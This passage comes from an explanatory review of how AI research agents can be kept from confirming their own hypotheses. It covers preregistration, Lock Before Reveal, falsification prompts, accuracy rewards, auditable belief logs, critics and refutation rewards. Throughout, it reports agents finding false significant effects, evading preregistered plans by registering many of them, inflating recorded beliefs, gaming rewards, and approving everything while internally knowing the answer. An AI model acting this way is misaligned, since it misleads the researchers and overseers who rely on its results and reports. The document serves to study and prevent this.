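POPPER accepted 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. On the interleukin-2 task, its error rates were similar to those of nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, and it worked 9.7 times as fast, though the group was too small to rule out a real difference in accuracy. The mathematics doesn't prevent an incompetent agent from reaching false conclusions. With Claude Haiku 3.5 in place of Claude Sonnet 3.5, the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 task was 78%.

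POPPER is also less Popperian than its name suggests, because its tests are designed to refute the claim that there is *no* effect. Every successful "falsification" therefore supports the original hypothesis. The procedure is severe, since a false hypothesis will rarely pass, but POPPER can only fail to accept a hypothesis, not conclude that it is false. It could also accept the wrong explanation for a real effect, as the chemist would with a compound that bleaches the dye.

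### Fixing choices before the results

A journal accepts a registered report before the results are known, so it can't select studies by their results, and psychologists' hypotheses are supported much less often in that format. A grader could likewise reward an agent's plan before the agent runs it, so that the outcome couldn't affect the reward. Scoring plans by how rarely a false hypothesis would pass would favour severe tests. The developer would still have to check that the agent followed the plan, since an agent that had already been rewarded would have little reason to do the work well.

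He and colleagues, whose agents searched for significant effects in data that had none, propose a rule called Lock Before Reveal for agents that need to learn from their data as they go. The software divides the data into batches. Before each batch is revealed, the agent proposes changes to the analysis and the software locks it. The results from that batch then become a permanent part of the final estimate. The agent can use them to improve its analysis of the next batch, but not to redo the analysis of this one.

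Under this rule, the eleven models had false-positive rates of 5.4% to 7.9%, down from an average of 11% when they searched the full data. These rates are about the same as those of their first analyses, before any search, so the rule seems to remove the errors that searching adds but not the ones already there. The protection comes from the timing. When He and colleagues ran all the analyses that models had proposed under the rule on the full data and reported the most significant one, the rate rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

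The rule also wastes less data than the usual precaution of setting some aside for the search. When there was a real effect, the rule made the agent's confidence intervals 13% to 17% narrower than with no adjustment, while setting aside three of the ten batches made them 2% to 7% wider. In this version, the agent was rewarded when a proposed change improved predictions for the new batch. The reward didn't depend on the size or significance of the effect, so the agent gained nothing by supporting the hypothesis. But the rule applies only to the analysis, so an agent that designed its own experiment could still choose a test that the hypothesis would easily pass, even if it analysed the results correctly.

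Registering a plan in advance offers less protection when a language model does the measuring, because a researcher can try many prompts on an existing model before registering one. Thomas and colleagues therefore have the researcher register a plan for a model that has not been released yet. The plan lists the prompts, the settings, the statistical test and the conditions a future model must meet, and the researcher runs it on the first new model that meets them.

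This rule stopped roughly three quarters of the false effects in tests. It still stopped at least 60% when the researcher deliberately registered the prompt and settings that had produced the largest false effect or had worked on the most models. Real effects showed up on the new model about as often as they did when the researcher repeated the measurement on the same model. The wait for a new model averaged 14.5 days. But an agent could get around the rule by registering many plans. If each false effect independently had a 26% chance of surviving, at least one of five would survive 78% of the time, so readers would need to see all five registrations.

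*EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that applies the same principle to experiments. Each candidate law comes with a prediction that the agent can't change once experiments begin. One result can then eliminate every law whose prediction it contradicts. The agent accepts a law that fits the earlier data only if it also correctly predicts a result held back for this test.

### Training better habits

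Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts, both borrowed from research on people, on their version of Wason's number game. The Dual-Goal prompt tells the model to look for two rules at once, one for "DAX" and one for "MED". Sets of numbers that fit the hidden rule are DAX and all others are MED, so a set that breaks the hidden rule is an example of the other rule the model is looking for. The Think-in-Opposites prompt tells the model to pick a property of its last test and try numbers with the opposite property.

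The prompts reportedly raised average success from 42% to 56%, which matches the results for the six models that ran in reasoning mode. Among the five that didn't, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, while Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. Longer reasoning may explain part of the improvement, since Dual-Goal nearly doubled how much Qwen3-8B wrote per turn. But it can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-14B improved from 34% to 58% while writing about as much as before.

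The prompts also suit this game because most of its hidden rules are broad. A general instruction to test opposites would hinder the chemist looking for rare blockers.

To make the habit permanent, Jhaveri and colleagues collected the tests that models had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt and trained the models to propose similar tests under the ordinary prompt. The training included tests from games the models had failed to solve, so the models weren't just copying what had worked. They got better at the number game and at the Blicket task, in which an agent places objects on a machine and works out which ones activate it and by what rule. On the Blicket task, though, they did worse than models given the Think-in-Opposites prompt for that task.

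The training also helped an 8-billion-parameter model correct its mathematics. When allowed up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems in one competition set instead of 33%. The gains for a 32-billion-parameter model were small enough to be due to chance. The models were told when their answers were wrong, so the result doesn't show that they would look for their own mistakes. Jhaveri and colleagues also didn't test whether the habit would survive later training with a support reward.

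Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to analyse data correctly, whatever the result. A program generated 8,642 practice tasks along with the right p-value for each. The agent chose a statistical method, ran the analysis, and reported a p-value and a conclusion. Nine tenths of the reward depended on how close its p-value was to the right one, and the rest on whether the conclusion was right:

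closeness = exp(−|z(reported p) − z(right p)|)

Here z converts a p-value to a standard scale of evidence, capped at 5. If the right p-value is 0.20, an agent that reports 0.20 earns the full reward of 1, while one that finds a way to report 0.04 earns 0.42. A reward for significance would give the first agent nothing and the second the full reward.

Miao and colleagues then tested the agents on 425 tasks based on real data from economics, biology and medicine. Some tasks included traps, such as a few extreme values that create a false association.

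| Model | Right conclusion, easy tasks | Right conclusion, hard tasks | Conclusion and p-value right, easy | Conclusion and p-value right, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, before training | 78.5% | 51.5% | 41.4% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B, after training | 87.4% | 65.8% | 64.2% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 58.3% | 64.7% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 46.8% | 54.2% | 26.3% |

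This is good evidence that an accuracy reward improves analysis, and that the improvement carries over from artificial data to real data. Much of the improvement is in basic competence, though. With the 7-billion-parameter version, analyses that failed to run properly fell from 185 to 36, while those that used the wrong method fell from 50 to 29. The reward also requires an answer key, and each task came with one hypothesis and one dataset. The agents never had to choose an experiment or correct for having tried several analyses.

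### Keeping a record and adding a critic

An outsider can't tell whether an agent ignored a refutation if the agent never wrote down what it believed. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes a log called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent registers each hypothesis with a prior probability and a prediction. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and it can't delete earlier entries. The software lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. If the agent can't test a hypothesis further, it has to shelve that hypothesis and give a reason.

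The log was tested on questions about why certain compounds prefer particular crystal structures. Confidence in one hypothesis fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and confidence in a revised version fell from 0.58 to 0.18. These failures redirected the search. An agent without the log spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The difference is partly due to the setup, because only the agent with the log had a tool for recording its beliefs.

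No hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 was overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high priors only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested them severely enough. The log isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the agent states its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence. An agent could record a positive result from the soft test, raise its belief from 0.60 to 0.85 instead of 0.64, and mark the hypothesis as supported. An auditor could still find the entry, and Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding an independent agent to review the evidence.

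Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want attempted refutation to become a condition of publication. They argue that agents have made looking for flaws so easy that authors no longer have an excuse for not trying. In each paper based on existing data, researchers would include their best attempt to refute its main claim, along with code that lets a reviewer's agent try to do the same.

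To show the need for this, they gave two agents the same American health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relationship. Both succeeded (p = 0.0006 and p = 0.855, respectively). The results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's confidence interval includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had found only that its analysis couldn't rule out a small effect. A critic would have noticed this by comparing the intervals, but might have missed it by comparing the p-values.

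Fa and Culjak didn't test their proposal, but *FALCA* (2026) offers a small piece of evidence from web search. Its developers trained a searching agent with help from a second agent, a critic that looks for reasons the current answer is wrong. In one run, the critic's report led the searcher to drop a wrong answer and find the right one. Fa and Culjak point out, however, that POPPER has so far worked only with existing databases, and that ruling out a rival explanation often takes a new experiment. A critic that only rereads existing data can't, for example, run the dye control needed for the bleaching compound.

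### Cheap refutations

A developer might try rewarding refutation directly, but an agent could exploit that reward too. Suppose the chemist's agent earns a point for each negative result. The severe test then earns 0.42 points on average, while a harsher test, which 80% of blockers and 95% of duds fail, earns 0.86. An agent can build such a test by accident, as happened when one made its simulated slips too faint. The developer can correct this by penalizing false refutations, as with false positives. In 100 compounds, the severe test wrongly rejects 6 blockers and the harsher test rejects 48, so a penalty above 1.05 points for each false refutation makes the severe test the better choice.

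The agent could also propose hypotheses that nobody believes. If a compound had a 2% chance of working, the severe test would come out negative 88% of the time. A reward for expected information gain would give only 0.05 bits for this test, instead of 0.51. But someone other than the agent must estimate the 2%, because the agent could otherwise claim that it had thought the compound promising.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) rewards a hypothesis when experimental results shift the probability that a language model assigns to it. The software estimates this probability by asking the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the results. A refutation can therefore earn as much as a confirmation, but refuting an absurd idea earns nothing if the model already rejected it. Agarwal, Adamson and McCallum (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific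 Discovery*, point out that the model's starting beliefs never change, so the search can keep earning rewards for surprise by testing variations on one finding. They update those beliefs with earlier results and filter out redundant hypotheses. This raised total surprise by an average of 31% across five fields, counting only what was still surprising after the earlier results.

These systems use surprise to guide a search. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used a reward for refutation in training. In one task, a model sees a short program and must either call it correct or call it buggy and supply an input that makes it fail. The software checks the input, but it can't confirm that a program is correct, so it gives the reward b for that answer every time. A successful refutation earns r. If the model's attempts on buggy programs succeed with probability p, looking for the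 bug earns more than approving the program only when:

p × r ÷ b > 1

One model started with p at 0.735, so the reward for a successful refutation had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an approval. In seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above the threshold ended with the model approving nearly everything, but models trained well below it did learn to do so. On the easier logic puzzles, the model's internal activity still revealed the right answer after the model had stopped giving it.

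Checking whether refutations were valid also mattered. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded valid and invalid refutations alike and gave the same average reward at the start. Slightly below the threshold on the easier logic puzzles, all four models trained with the checker recovered after an early fall and ended up identifying 68% to 85% of the false claims, while all four trained with the lottery stopped refuting. With the checker, unlike the lottery, a model could increase its reward by getting better at refutation.

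Too large a reward for refutation made the code models worse at recognising correct programs. When the ratio in the formula was 2, they recognised about as many as before training. When it was 3, one model recognised only 45% and the other 52%. Training on buggy programs had strengthened a general habit of answering "buggy", even though false alarms earned no reward, because no input can expose a bug in a correct program.

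A developer can start with a generous reward and reduce it once the model has improved, so that the reward isn't too high for long. On harder logic puzzles, three models trained this way still identified at least 67% of false claims, compared with at most 47% for models that had the lower reward from the start. Few laboratories have such a reliable checker, though. A single failing input proves that a program is wrong, but the chemist's severe test gives a negative result for one real blocker in ten, so someone would have to replicate the refutations too.
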